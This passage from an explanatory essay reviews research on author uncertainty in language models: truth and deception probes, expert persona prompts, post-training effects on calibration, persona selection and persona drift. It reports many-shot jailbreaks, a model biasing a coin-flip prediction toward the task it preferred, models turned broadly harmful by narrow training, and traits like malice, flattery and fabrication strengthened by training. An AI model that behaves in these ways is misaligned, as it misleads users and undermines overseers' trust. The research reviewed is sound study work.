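Their training experiment is more informative. They trained Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 164. Human raters judged 58% of its answers truthful, up from 32% before the training. Training on false answers lowered the share to 7%. The test questions were factually unrelated to the training questions, so Alpaca must already have had many of the facts. Training on ordinary trivia questions, which have no popular wrong answers, did not help. However, many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so a model can improve just by learning to answer "no". On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, though training on false answers still lowered it to 31%.

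To control who wrote what, Joshi and colleagues also built a toy arithmetic dataset. Each line of text named an agent and gave an equation with an invented operator. Every operator had two meanings, one of which the researchers arbitrarily chose as the true one. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning, addition, and 1 under its false meaning, subtraction. In one version of the dataset, some agents were reliable on every operator and others on none. In another, each agent was reliable on some operators and unreliable on the rest.

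The researchers trained a four-layer network on these equations, then tested it on an operator that it had never seen certain agents use. In the world with generally reliable agents, it predicted true answers from an agent who had been truthful on other operators and false answers from one who had not. In the other world the pattern was not clear, and the network even predicted false answers from the most truthful agent. A network can therefore learn how reliable an author is and apply that to a new subject, provided that authors in the training text differ in reliability.

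The network also represented the true answer when it was about to write a false one. Just before it answered, linear probes could recover the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, for both reliable and unreliable agents. Probes for an unrelated operation's answer were right at most 48% of the time. The network seemed to compute both answers and then output the one that fit the agent. Its task was easier than a language model's, though, because each line named its agent and both answers were equally easy to compute.

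Ordinary text doesn't label its authors as reliable or unreliable, but phrases such as "I'm certain it's" and "Wikipedia says it's" give some indication. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, added fifty such phrases to trivia questions and had OpenAI's models complete the answers. GPT-3 was less accurate after expressions of certainty (40% on average) than after tentative ones (47%). Phrases that indicated a source raised accuracy on three of the four sets of questions, even though the researchers had made up the attributions.

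The differences were largest for capital cities. Many phrases gave perfect accuracy there, but "We realize it's" gave 14%. GPT-3 could clearly name the capitals, so the phrase must have changed what kind of text it was predicting. In some of the failures, GPT-3 may not have named a city at all, since "We realize it's" is an odd way to begin an answer.

Zhou and colleagues tried to explain the general pattern by counting phrases from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange in a popular collection of training text. "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. The phrases of certainty were therefore 2.7 times as common in questions as in answers, while the tentative phrases were about twice as common in answers. The model may have learned that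 people who sound sure are often asking for help. The counts fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers didn't retrain a model on text with different proportions.

The effect was smaller in a stronger model. On one set of trivia questions, hedges beat expressions of certainty by 7.6 percentage points for GPT-3 and by 2.9 for GPT-4. In *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) tested the more basic question of whether models know when to use such words. In one of their stories, a toy is in one of three boxes, and the model must decide whether the toy "may" or "has to" be in the blue one. Open models with 70 or 72 billion parameters chose correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Models with 7 or 8 billion were correct 51% to 72% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A model that can't use these words properly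 is unlikely to draw sound conclusions about an author from them.

### Whose belief a truth probe reads

A truth probe is a classifier that tries to read the true answer from a network's activations, where it may be present even when the output is false. Such probes are often slightly more accurate than the model's outputs, which led some researchers to conclude that models "lie". *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined this claim with two older base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On science exam questions, GPT-J's outputs were right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from web searches, the figures were 61.8% and 62.5%. On CREAK, a set of true and false assertions, they were 50.4% and 71.0%.

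If a model knows the truth but is imitating a mistaken or lying author, its output should assign high probability to the falsehood while the probe assigns high probability to the truth. Such conflicts were rare on BoolQ and the science questions. In most disagreements there, the output or the probe had low confidence, and the probe's advantage came largely from better calibration. CREAK had more of these conflicts, but the probe also made many mistakes on it.

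The comparison also favoured the probe, which was trained on many labelled examples, while the model was given none. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed slightly ahead on BoolQ. So a probe being more accurate than the output doesn't by itself show that the model is withholding something. The output may be worse because the prompt doesn't make clear what kind of answer should follow.

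Labelled examples are only available where people already know the answers. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to find the truth without labels. It pairs each question with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no", and looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two versions, $p_+$ and $p_-$, minimise

$$L = \big[p_+ - (1-p_-)\big]^2 + \min(p_+,\,p_-)^2.$$

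The first term penalises a probe if its probabilities for a statement and its negation don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5. If the question is whether water boils at 50°C, a probe that reads the truth gives 0 to "yes" and 1 to "no", while a probe that reads the mistaken character's opinion gives the reverse. Both have zero loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by reading any yes-or-no property of the questions.

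They then showed that this happens in practice. In one experiment, they gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews, each followed by a randomly chosen statement that Alice thought the review was positive or negative. CCS and two other unsupervised methods produced probes that predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's actual sentiment poorly. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everybody copies, and ended with somebody else about to give an opinion. That person would presumably copy Alice, so the probes may have been detecting what the next speaker would say.

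Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might instead only detect whether the final "positive" or "negative" matches the one in Alice's remark. This can't account for the results of another of their experiments, in which Alice sorted texts by topic. She answered correctly except when the text was about a company, when she deliberately answered wrong because she disliked capitalism. The model then read a new text that she hadn't yet sorted. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the true topic.

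Probes trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments. But people supply the labels, so the probes might learn what people usually assert instead of what is true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested such probes on falsehoods that an imitated author would have believed. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five general types from the same periods. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would probably have accepted and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through a "luminiferous aether".

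The probe gave higher scores to falsehoods the character would have accepted than to matched falsehoods, and this held for all fifteen characters when a prompt assigned the role. But the scores changed much less than the model's answers did. After the researchers trained Llama on 300 answers written in character, it took on the character's identity in 98% of its replies to questions about who it was. Yet the scores of the falsehoods the character believed rose by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. When a user replied that many experts disagreed, the model defended those falsehoods just 14% of the time.

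Those falsehoods had a score of 0.43 after training, so they must have started at about 0.38, already well above the average falsehood. Many people once wrote that the aether carries light, so that starting score fits Sturgeon and colleagues' own concern that the probe may partly measure how likely a statement is to appear in text.

Some kinds of training changed the probe's scores more. One method trained the model first to prefer replies that fit a written description of the character, and then to describe itself as that character. This raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended the falsehoods 62% of the time. In models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training, the scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. That figure comes from a different set of statements, so the comparison is rough. Still, a probe's score isn't a fixed record of what the model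 knew before training gave it a different character.

Another kind of probe is meant to detect whether an author is being honest. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had small Llama models answer questions in deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact-checker. They found the few directions along which the average activations for these roles differed most, and trained deception probes using only those directions. For most pairs of datasets, a probe trained this way on one dataset detected deception in the other better than a probe trained on the full activations. Such probes might help distinguish a lying author from a mistaken one, but they can't show whether a sincere statement is true.

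### What naming an expert can and cannot do

Suppose a model has the facts needed to answer 70 of 100 questions. The likely authors would answer 50 of these correctly and repeat a misconception on the other 20. The model guesses on the remaining 30 questions and gets 10 right. With an ordinary prompt, the model's most probable answer is right 60 times, and with strong evidence that an expert is writing, it is right 80 times. Describing an even greater expert would not help, because the model has no more facts to use.

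Imitating an expert might even make the model less reliable on facts it hasn't learned, because experts admit ignorance less often. Suppose ordinary authors answer "I don't know" to 60% of questions about obscure birthdays, and biographers to only 5%. A model that has never seen the date will then give a false one in about 40% of samples when imitating an ordinary author and about 95% when imitating a biographer.

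The Professor Smith prompt for TruthfulQA avoided this problem by letting the professor decline to answer. In the wording that Farquhar and colleagues reprint, the professor was to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. TruthfulQA counts that reply as truthful, so some of the improvement that Andreas reported may have come from the model declining to answer rather than from facts it knew but had not stated. Farquhar and colleagues found that the prompt also made unsupervised probes more accurate on Chinchilla. The instructions also helped without the professor, so the name may matter less than the description of how careful the answers are.

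Recent studies of expert prompts have mostly found small effects. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open post-trained models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Telling the model that it was an expert improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Each step up in the expert's specialisation, for example from mathematics to abstract algebra, added an average of 0.8 percentage points.

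They also tried details that should be irrelevant, such as a name or a favourite colour. These lowered accuracy on average, and by almost 30 points in the worst cases. Someone's favourite colour is hardly evidence of whether they know physics, so the models must have been reacting to something other than the author's likely knowledge. Comparing an expert prompt only with no prompt doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the expertise.

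Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short description of the expert and 66.3% with a long one. Lettered options already suggest an answer key, so the persona probably removed little uncertainty about the author. That would explain why accuracy didn't improve, but not why it fell. Hu and colleagues suggest that the description makes the model focus more on following instructions and less on recalling facts.

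In one example from Hu and colleagues, a model correctly calculated the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice when it had no persona, but got it wrong when prompted to act as a mathematics expert. On open-ended science questions, a science persona raised the average score by 0.60 on a ten-point scale. Hu and colleagues attribute this increase to a more structured format, which the grading model scored higher, and say that the persona added no factual knowledge.

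Neither study directly tested whether expert prompts bring out knowledge the model already has, which would require sorting the questions by whether the model knows the answer. One could do this by asking each question with prompts that imply many different authors, then separating out the questions the model never gets right. If expert prompts do bring out knowledge, they should barely help on those questions but should help on the rest, especially where the usual answer is a popular mistake.

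An expert role in a prompt can bring out knowledge that a model otherwise leaves out of its reply. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared replies to real users' requests that assigned the model a role with replies to the same requests without the role. One request was about detecting and preventing sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. When it included the words "as a data scientist", the reply warned that giving a lot of fluid, the standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. Without those words, the reply gave a generic method for predicting sepsis. The words contain no medical information, so the model must already have known about the danger. Roles raised the score for expert depth in seven of the eight models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

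In six of the eight, a role also led to more specific details with no basis in the conversation, such as statistics, citations and named institutions. The changes were small, at most about 2.5 percentage points on the scale for avoiding such details. In the largest Qwen model, 7.3% of the replies written in a role failed this measure, and statistics accounted for about a third of the failures. Ji and colleagues did not check the details against outside sources, so some may have been true. The increase disappeared when they adjusted for length, which suggests that roles add unsupported details by making replies longer and more elaborate.

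That is still a disadvantage for the user, who receives the longer reply. Experts give figures and references, so a model imitating one will tend to produce them even where it hasn't learned any. In the four Qwen models, the score for avoiding unsupported detail fell by 7 to 8 points between the first and second replies and hadn't recovered by the fifth. Ji and colleagues scored each reply together with the conversation before it, so part of this fall comes from details invented in earlier replies.

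## What post-training does to the spread of possible answers

Post-training makes the Assistant the default role in every conversation, whereas a role given in a prompt affects only one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described an influential post-training method in 2022. They collected people's demonstrations of good replies, trained GPT-3 on them, and then trained it further with human feedback.

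For the Australia prompt, we want post-training to remove the 30% on "Sydney", because an assistant that knows geography has no reason to write it. It is harder to say what should happen in case B, where the author was reliable from the start and the model splits 70/30 between two towns because it hasn't learned which one is the district's seat. The three main accounts of what a model's probabilities mean after post-training have different implications for this case.

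### Narrowing the choice of author

Marks and colleagues call their theory the persona selection model, where "model" means a theory of AI assistants and not a network. In this theory, pretraining gives the network a distribution over personas, and each post-training example is evidence about which persona the Assistant is. Personas that would probably have given the reply in the example gain weight, and the others lose it. For requests $x_i$ and replies $y_i$, an ideal version of the update is

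$$P(a \mid \text{training}) \propto P(a) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x_i, a).$$

Weak evidence about who is writing adds up quickly. Suppose a helpful expert starts with a thousandth of the weight among possible writers, and is only 10% more likely than the others to write each training reply. After 100 examples the expert has 93% of the weight, and after 200 the odds are about 190,000 to 1 in the expert's favor.

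If training selects a reliable expert, the probability of the true answer rises to about 100% in case A, where 30% of likely authors made a mistake, and in case C, where most of them did. Case B stays at 70/30 because the model was already predicting a reliable expert. Training then removes the entropy due to uncertainty about the author, $I(Y;A)$, and leaves the entropy due to uncertainty about the fact, $I(Y;W \mid A)$. A post-trained model's probabilities would then be more useful than a base model's, since a probability of 70% could only reflect uncertainty about the fact.

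There is good evidence that post-training builds the Assistant out of material from pretraining. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activations into separate features. Marks and colleagues report that features found in a base model usually represent similar concepts after post-training. Some features respond to secretive or sarcastic people in ordinary text, and adding these features to the activations makes the Assistant secretive or sarcastic. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be biased, because features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones.

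A model can also learn how a character behaves from facts about it, without demonstrations. In one experiment, a model trained on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German" answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. The Qwen3 test described earlier, which tried to give a persona false beliefs in a similar way, had much weaker results.

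Outside a chat, a post-trained model still seems to predict text by many kinds of author. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a programming notebook and continued with the notebook's metadata. So post-training narrows the spread of possible answers mainly in the Assistant's turns.

A strict version of the theory would treat post-training as conditioning only, so that the network remains a pure predictor but assigns different probabilities to the possible authors. Marks and colleagues consider this too strong. In one of their experiments, the user offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 two tasks and let a coin flip decide between them. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The text broke off just before the user reported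 the result. Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the prompt, it tended to favour the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

Here, post-training distorted the model's probabilities for a fair coin, a simple case of uncertainty about the world. A narrower choice of persona for the Assistant doesn't explain the change, because the user was speaking. It seems more likely that a tendency trained into the Assistant's replies also affected predictions about other people and events.

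New abilities are also a problem for the strict version, because changing the weights on existing authors can't add knowledge that none of them had. Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. Models had trouble learning unfamiliar encryption schemes in post-training, but small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. The persona selection model itself allows for new abilities, as things the network learns about the Assistant. It isn't meant to explain everything an assistant does.

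### Choosing what to say

Paul Christiano, one of Ouyang's co-authors, gave a different account in a March 2023 LessWrong discussion of why post-training had made GPT-4 less calibrated. If a model assigns an 80% probability to answer A and 20% to B, Christiano would generally want it to answer A every time, or better still "probably A", rather than answer B in one conversation out of five. With a suitable prompt, a base model outputs its probabilities for the answer, or at least, Christiano added, for the answer that would appear on the internet. A model trained on human feedback outputs a distribution over things to say, optimised for high ratings, so we should expect nearly all the probability to go to the best reply.

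The arithmetic is simple if a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A model that answers A with probability $q$ earns on average

$$0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.$$

The expected score rises linearly with $q$, so the best choice is $q = 1$, which earns 0.80. Matching the evidence with $q = 0.8$ earns only 0.68. Under log loss, $q = 0.8$ is optimal. The best output therefore depends on the scoring method, even when the model's evidence is the same.

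In practice, developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, partly to stop training from producing strange text that happens to score well. Let $p(y)$ be the starting model's probability for answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the new probability, $r(y)$ the expected reward and $b$ the strength of the penalty. For simplicity, take the starting model to be the base model. Training then tries to maximise

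$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; b \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ must be the same for every answer:

$$r(y) - b \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)} - b = \text{constant}.$$

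Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{r(y)/b}.$$

Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Now take case B with $b = 0.1$. Over many such questions, the town that the model favours is right 70% of the time, so naming it earns 0.7 on average and naming the other town earns 0.3. (Training on a particular district could teach the model that district's seat. For districts that aren't in the training questions, all it can learn is to name the town it already favours.) The odds on the favoured town become

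$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times e^{(0.7-0.3)/0.1} = 2.33 \times 54.6 \approx 127,$$

which is a probability of 99.2%. The entropy falls from 0.88 bits to 0.07. With a stronger penalty, $b = 1$, the probability would rise only to 78%, and as $b$ approaches zero it approaches the 100% that Christiano described.

The next table applies the formula to all three cases, with $b = 0.1$ and a grader who knows the right answers.

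| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer before training | 70% | 70% or 30% | 30% |
| True answer after training | 99.998% | 99.2% or 0.8% | 99.99% |
| Top answer after training | 99.998% | 99.2% | 99.99% |
| Model's evidence for that answer | 100% | 70% | 100% |

In cases A and C, training has removed the author uncertainty, and the model's output now reflects the information it has. In case B the output has changed just as much, but training has added no information about the district, and the most probable town is still wrong on 30% of such questions. Training therefore removes author uncertainty but also hides world uncertainty, and a hundred sampled answers will agree almost completely in all three cases.

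Case C also depends on the grader. If the grader believes the popular falsehood and rewards it, the probability of the true answer falls from 30% to 0.002%. A base model that had learned the fact would still give it in some samples.

The 70% isn't necessarily lost. If a model starts with probability $p$ on the likelier of two answers and the rewards are $p$ and $1-p$, the new log odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{2p-1}{b}.$$

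This always increases with $p$, so anyone who knew $b$ could recover $p$ from it. With $b = 0.1$, starting probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% become 91.7%, 99.2%, 99.94% and 99.996%. Sampling at a temperature of 5.5, which divides the log odds by 5.5, brings these back to 61%, 71%, 79% and 86%. This may be why Kadavath and colleagues could largely repair a post-trained model's calibration just by raising the temperature. But this correction works only if the reward depends on the chance of being right in the same way on every question. If graders also reward confidence or a popular opinion, no single temperature will recover the original probabilities.

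*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the starting model. The formula implies the same relation for small changes. It gives a gain in reward of about $\sigma^2/b$ and a divergence of about $\sigma^2/2b^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the starting model's answers, so the gain is about $\sigma$ times the square root of twice the divergence. This is only weak evidence for the formula, because almost any smooth change away from the starting model would begin with the same relation.

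One problem for Christiano's account is that entropy can fall even when no reply is better than another. If all the rewards are equal, the exponential factors cancel and the starting probabilities should not change. But *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Park and colleagues on two common reinforcement learning methods that limit how far a single training step can change a probability. These limits lowered entropy even when the rewards were random. Some of the sharpening may therefore be a side effect of the algorithm, unrelated to choosing the best answer.

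Another participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that the account doesn't explain why GPT-4's calibration worsened much less between 10% and 40% than between 60% and 90%. A third thought it curious that human feedback doesn't work as a proper scoring rule on plain factual questions. It could if the reward depended on the probability the model assigned to the right answer, but graders usually see only the answer.

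Persona selection predicts 70/30 in case B, while Christiano's account predicts nearly 100/0. A supporter of persona selection could reply that one possible author knows exactly what the model knows about the district and always names the likelier town. This author would write the same name whichever town was really the seat, so selecting them would also take the prediction to 100%. But if this reply is right, persona selection makes no definite prediction about case B until someone specifies what the Assistant knows and whether it guesses.

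The two accounts may describe different stages of post-training. Persona selection fits the imitation of demonstrations, which uses log loss, and Christiano's account fits preference training, which doesn't. In the Mistral-7B comparison, the harm to calibration came from direct preference optimization (DPO).

### From predicting a character to acting as one

In pretraining, a network's predictions don't affect the text it reads next, whereas in a conversation every token the model outputs becomes part of its next input. G. and Lindsey argue that post-training makes the model sensitive to this difference, since it usually trains only the Assistant's turns and often rewards results instead of likely text. They propose that the model shifts from simulating a character to "enaction", treating the Assistant's words as its own actions. Such a model should recognise text it has written itself (on-policy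 text). It should also plan its replies and keep its output nearly deterministic, because random sampling could disrupt a plan.

They measured the entropy of the next-token distribution in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Five post-trained models each held conversations with a small model that played the user, and entropy was much lower on the Assistant's turns than on the user's. For Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text without chat formatting. About six equally likely tokens would give 1.74 nats, whereas at 0.02 nats, a single token has almost all the probability.

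Those two medians come from different kinds of text as well as different authors, and web pages may be harder to predict than an assistant's explanations. G. and Lindsey therefore had Llama read its own replies and those of four other post-trained models to the same 20 prompts, such as "How do vaccines work?". Its entropy was lowest on its own replies, whether they appeared as the Assistant's turn, as the user's turn or without chat formatting. Placing text in the Assistant's turn lowered the entropy further. They repeated the test with each of the five models as reader, and each had its lowest entropy on its own text. The gap was about 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with around 70 billion parameters, so a model's recognition of its own text can explain only a small part of the difference between chat and web text. The gap shrank in smaller models and was close to zero at 2 billion parameters.

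The base version of Llama showed almost no difference between the five sets of replies, and chat formatting had only a modest effect. The base model hadn't written any of these replies, so this result alone doesn't show that base models can't recognise their own text. A second experiment used OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model available at several stages of training, and tested each version on its own replies and other models' replies.

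| Stage of OLMo-3 | Entropy on its own text compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Base model | About the same |
| After training on demonstrations | Lower in the Assistant's turn, higher elsewhere |
| After DPO | Lower everywhere |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Lower still, with the largest change outside the Assistant's turn |

The effect appears after training on demonstrations, before any rewards are involved, so Christiano's account can't be the whole explanation. The result is also hard to reconcile with the enaction argument, which says that a model learns to recognise its own text because its output affects its later input. Neither demonstrations nor DPO requires the model to train on text it is generating at the time. G. and Lindsey call this surprising, and suggest that training on the Assistant's turns may first make the model more confident on those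 turns. Its own text would then contain fewer surprising tokens, which would make it more confident again.

Some of their other experiments support the link between surprise and confidence. They added one token at a time to a fixed text and measured how the entropy changed from $H$ to $H'$. The surprise of a token, $S$, is the model's log loss on it. The results roughly followed

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx \alpha\, \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta.$$

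When a token was more surprising than expected, the model became less certain about the next one. The slope $\alpha$ was similar for the base model on web text, the post-trained model on web text and the post-trained model in a chat. The intercept $\beta$ was near zero on web text and strongly negative in the chat, where entropy fell even if the token was exactly as surprising as expected. Position may explain part of this fall, since the chat measurements come from the start of a reply. G. and Lindsey also found a direction in the network's activations that tracks surprise, and pushing the activations along it raised or lowered the output entropy.

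Persona selection can explain much of this without enaction. A predictor that expects one particular Assistant should become less certain about the author when it reads a reply by Qwen, because the reply is evidence that somebody slightly different is writing. Other results fit this explanation. When prompted to be a pirate, Llama had lower entropy on text it had written as a pirate than on text it had written as somebody else. Entropy was lowest when Llama both wrote and read as the default Assistant. These tests show that the model is sensitive to who wrote a text, but they don't establish that it treats the text as its own action.

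These entropy figures also don't measure what the model knows. Much of the entropy in an essay about vaccines comes from wording, so a median of 0.02 nats mostly means that the model has settled on how to phrase its reply. It could write a false date with equally low entropy. G. and Lindsey's account makes no specific prediction for case B, although a model that limits randomness in its own replies would presumably name the same town nearly every time.

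### Settling on a topic before the first word

A request such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" has no correct answer. A base model spreads its probability over many foods because the request doesn't show who is answering or what they would choose. G. and Lindsey sampled 50 replies to each of eight requests like this, for things such as a sport, a philosopher or an invention. For all eight, the post-trained Llama's replies covered fewer topics than the base model's, and a larger share of them were about the most common topic.

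If persona selection is right, this happens because the Assistant has regular preferences. Christiano's account can explain it if graders like some topics slightly more than others. Suppose a base model gives ten foods 10% each, and one of them gets an extra reward of 0.2. With $b = 0.1$, the formula multiplies that food's weight by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, which raises its probability to about 45%. A preference too small for a grader to notice could therefore remove much of the variety.

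To test when the model chooses its answer, which a narrow range of answers doesn't show, G. and Lindsey wrote the first few words of the reply themselves, a technique called prefilling. The opening "Haggis is" fits a request to describe haggis, but it probably conflicts with the food Llama would have chosen when asked to think of one. For all eight topics, the post-trained model had higher entropy in the rest of its reply when the opening followed the open-ended request than when it followed the specific one. The effect was reversed in the base model, perhaps because the opening revealed which food the author had in mind.

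They also asked Llama to judge whether someone had prefilled its reply. On five topics where it usually detected this, they replaced its stored activations for the open-ended request with activations from the matching specific request. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict, which had been between 0.56 and 0.99, fell to 0.16 on one topic and below 0.01 on the other four. The model seems to store an intended topic while reading the request and later compare it with the reply. Changing only the part of the activations related to surprise and entropy did not change the verdict, so this stored intention works separately from the effect of surprise on entropy.

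This differs from the chatbot playing twenty questions, which Shanahan and colleagues described as never settling on an object. The situations are also different, because Llama was about to write about its topic, while the chatbot had to keep its object secret. But for ordinary replies, the choice among possible authors or topics may be nearly complete before sampling starts, in which case drawing more samples would reveal little about the alternatives. Most of these experiments used Llama and simple requests, and G. and Lindsey did not test long tasks in which a model's own text alternates with documents and tool output.

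### The Assistant as a point of comparison

Post-trained models can still play other characters, and the Assistant seems to affect how they do so. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarise 30 news articles in one sentence each as 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. Each character and the default Assistant then read the summaries and judged whether they had written them.

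The Assistant said it had written 89% of the librarian's summaries and 5% of the pirate's. The more its average entropy on a character's text exceeded that character's own entropy on the same text, the less often it claimed the text (correlation −0.81). Low entropy wasn't enough by itself, since the Assistant almost never claimed famous passages it had memorised, even though its entropy on them was very low.

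The professor and the librarian, who resemble the Assistant, also tended to claim a text when they found it nearly as predictable as its author did. This comparison failed for the more distinctive characters, whose claims depended more on whether they found the text easier to predict than the Assistant did. That also helps explain why the pirate claimed 97% of the dragon's summaries, while the dragon claimed only 30% of the pirate's.

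G. then used each of the 22 characters in place of the Assistant as the standard of comparison. For seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the Assistant was among the three best of the 23 standards, though another character sometimes did better. For characters who resemble the Assistant, the Assistant ranked between 15th and 22nd, and the base model wasn't a good standard either.

G. tentatively interprets the judgement as a test between two authors. Playing a character, the model compares

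$$\log P(\text{text} \mid \text{this character}) - \log P(\text{text} \mid \text{the Assistant}),$$

and claims the text if the difference is large enough. The real alternative is whoever wrote the text, but the prompt hasn't described that author, whereas the Assistant is always available as a default. If this is right, post-training has left the other authors in place and changed what the model compares them with. The evidence is a set of correlations in one model. On characters that G. had left out when fitting the rule, the correlation between predicted and actual claims was 0.47, so much of the variation is still unexplained.

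### The author uncertainty that remains

G. also tested the model with the wrong author in its instruction. Llama first answered a question about the night sky as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. G. then fed each reply back to it after an instruction that described it only as a helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, Llama's average surprise was two to three times as high as when the instruction named the right character, but the gap had narrowed considerably by the 80th token. This is the expected behavior of a predictor that starts with most of its probability on the Assistant as the author, then shifts it to another character as evidence arrives.

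In the persona selection model, post-training leaves a distribution over Assistants that each conversation can narrow or shift. Marks and colleagues use the model to explain many-shot jailbreaks, in which a prompt contains many examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests. Each example is evidence for an Assistant that complies with everything, and enough of them can outweigh the evidence from training.

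A model can also move away from the Assistant without anyone intending it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared a network's activations as it played different characters. The direction that accounted for the most variation measured how much a character resembles the Assistant. According to Anthropic's summary, *assistant axis*, the evaluator, consultant and analyst were at one end and the ghost, hermit and leviathan at the other, and the pattern appeared in all three models tested. Which direction accounts for the most variation depends partly on the characters that researchers include, but the direction's effect on behaviour doesn't. Pushing activations toward the Assistant's end made models more reliably helpful and harmless, and pushing them the other way made them more likely to identify as something else.

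Lu and colleagues found that movement along this axis predicts "persona drift", in which a model slips into harmful or bizarre behaviour that is out of character for the Assistant. Marks and colleagues recount that emotional conversations were one cause. They add that the same axis exists in these models' base versions, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. This supports their view that post-training selects a region that pretraining had already created. Because of drift, a long conversation can bring back author uncertainty that a short test would miss. If the characters at the far end of the axis are less reliable about facts, the model's answers could get worse as it drifts, even though its knowledge would be the same.

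Further training can change the default. The earlier example was a model that became broadly harmful after being trained to write insecure code. Marks and colleagues describe another, in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, and gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. The training had presumably not erased the information that there are now 50. The bird names changed the model's factual answer because they were evidence about when the author was writing, even though they weren't evidence about the number of states.

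The bird example suggests that models infer a character from their training data, because old bird names and 38 states are linked by the sort of person who would write both. The harmful models alone could have a different explanation, in which training on anything bad strengthens a general tendency toward bad behaviour. That wouldn't explain the bird example, since old bird names aren't bad. There is also evidence from inside GPT-4o, where a feature that controlled how harmful the model became after narrow training also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents.

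Training on mistakes can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) identified directions in the activations of two small open models that correspond to traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Training on wrong answers to mathematics problems strengthened all three. It would explain this if the models inferred what kind of person wrote the answers, because someone who confidently gives wrong solutions may be malicious, eager to please or careless about the truth. A model that has inferred such an author may also start inventing facts about history or medicine, even though the training data contained no false claims about either.

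The researchers could prevent much of the change by adding the unwanted direction to the activations during training and leaving it out afterwards. Because the added direction already supplied the trait, fitting the wrong answers required less change to the network's parameters, and its scores on general exam questions hardly fell. They also used the directions to find risky training examples in real conversations. Training on replies to vague requests encouraged the model to make things up, even when the replies weren't obviously wrong. The model may be learning from these examples that the Assistant is someone who answers without asking what the user meant.

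## Why assistants sound surer than they should

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, before and after post-training. Confidence closely matched accuracy before post-training but not after, and the two plots became the usual evidence that turning a model into an assistant harms its calibration.

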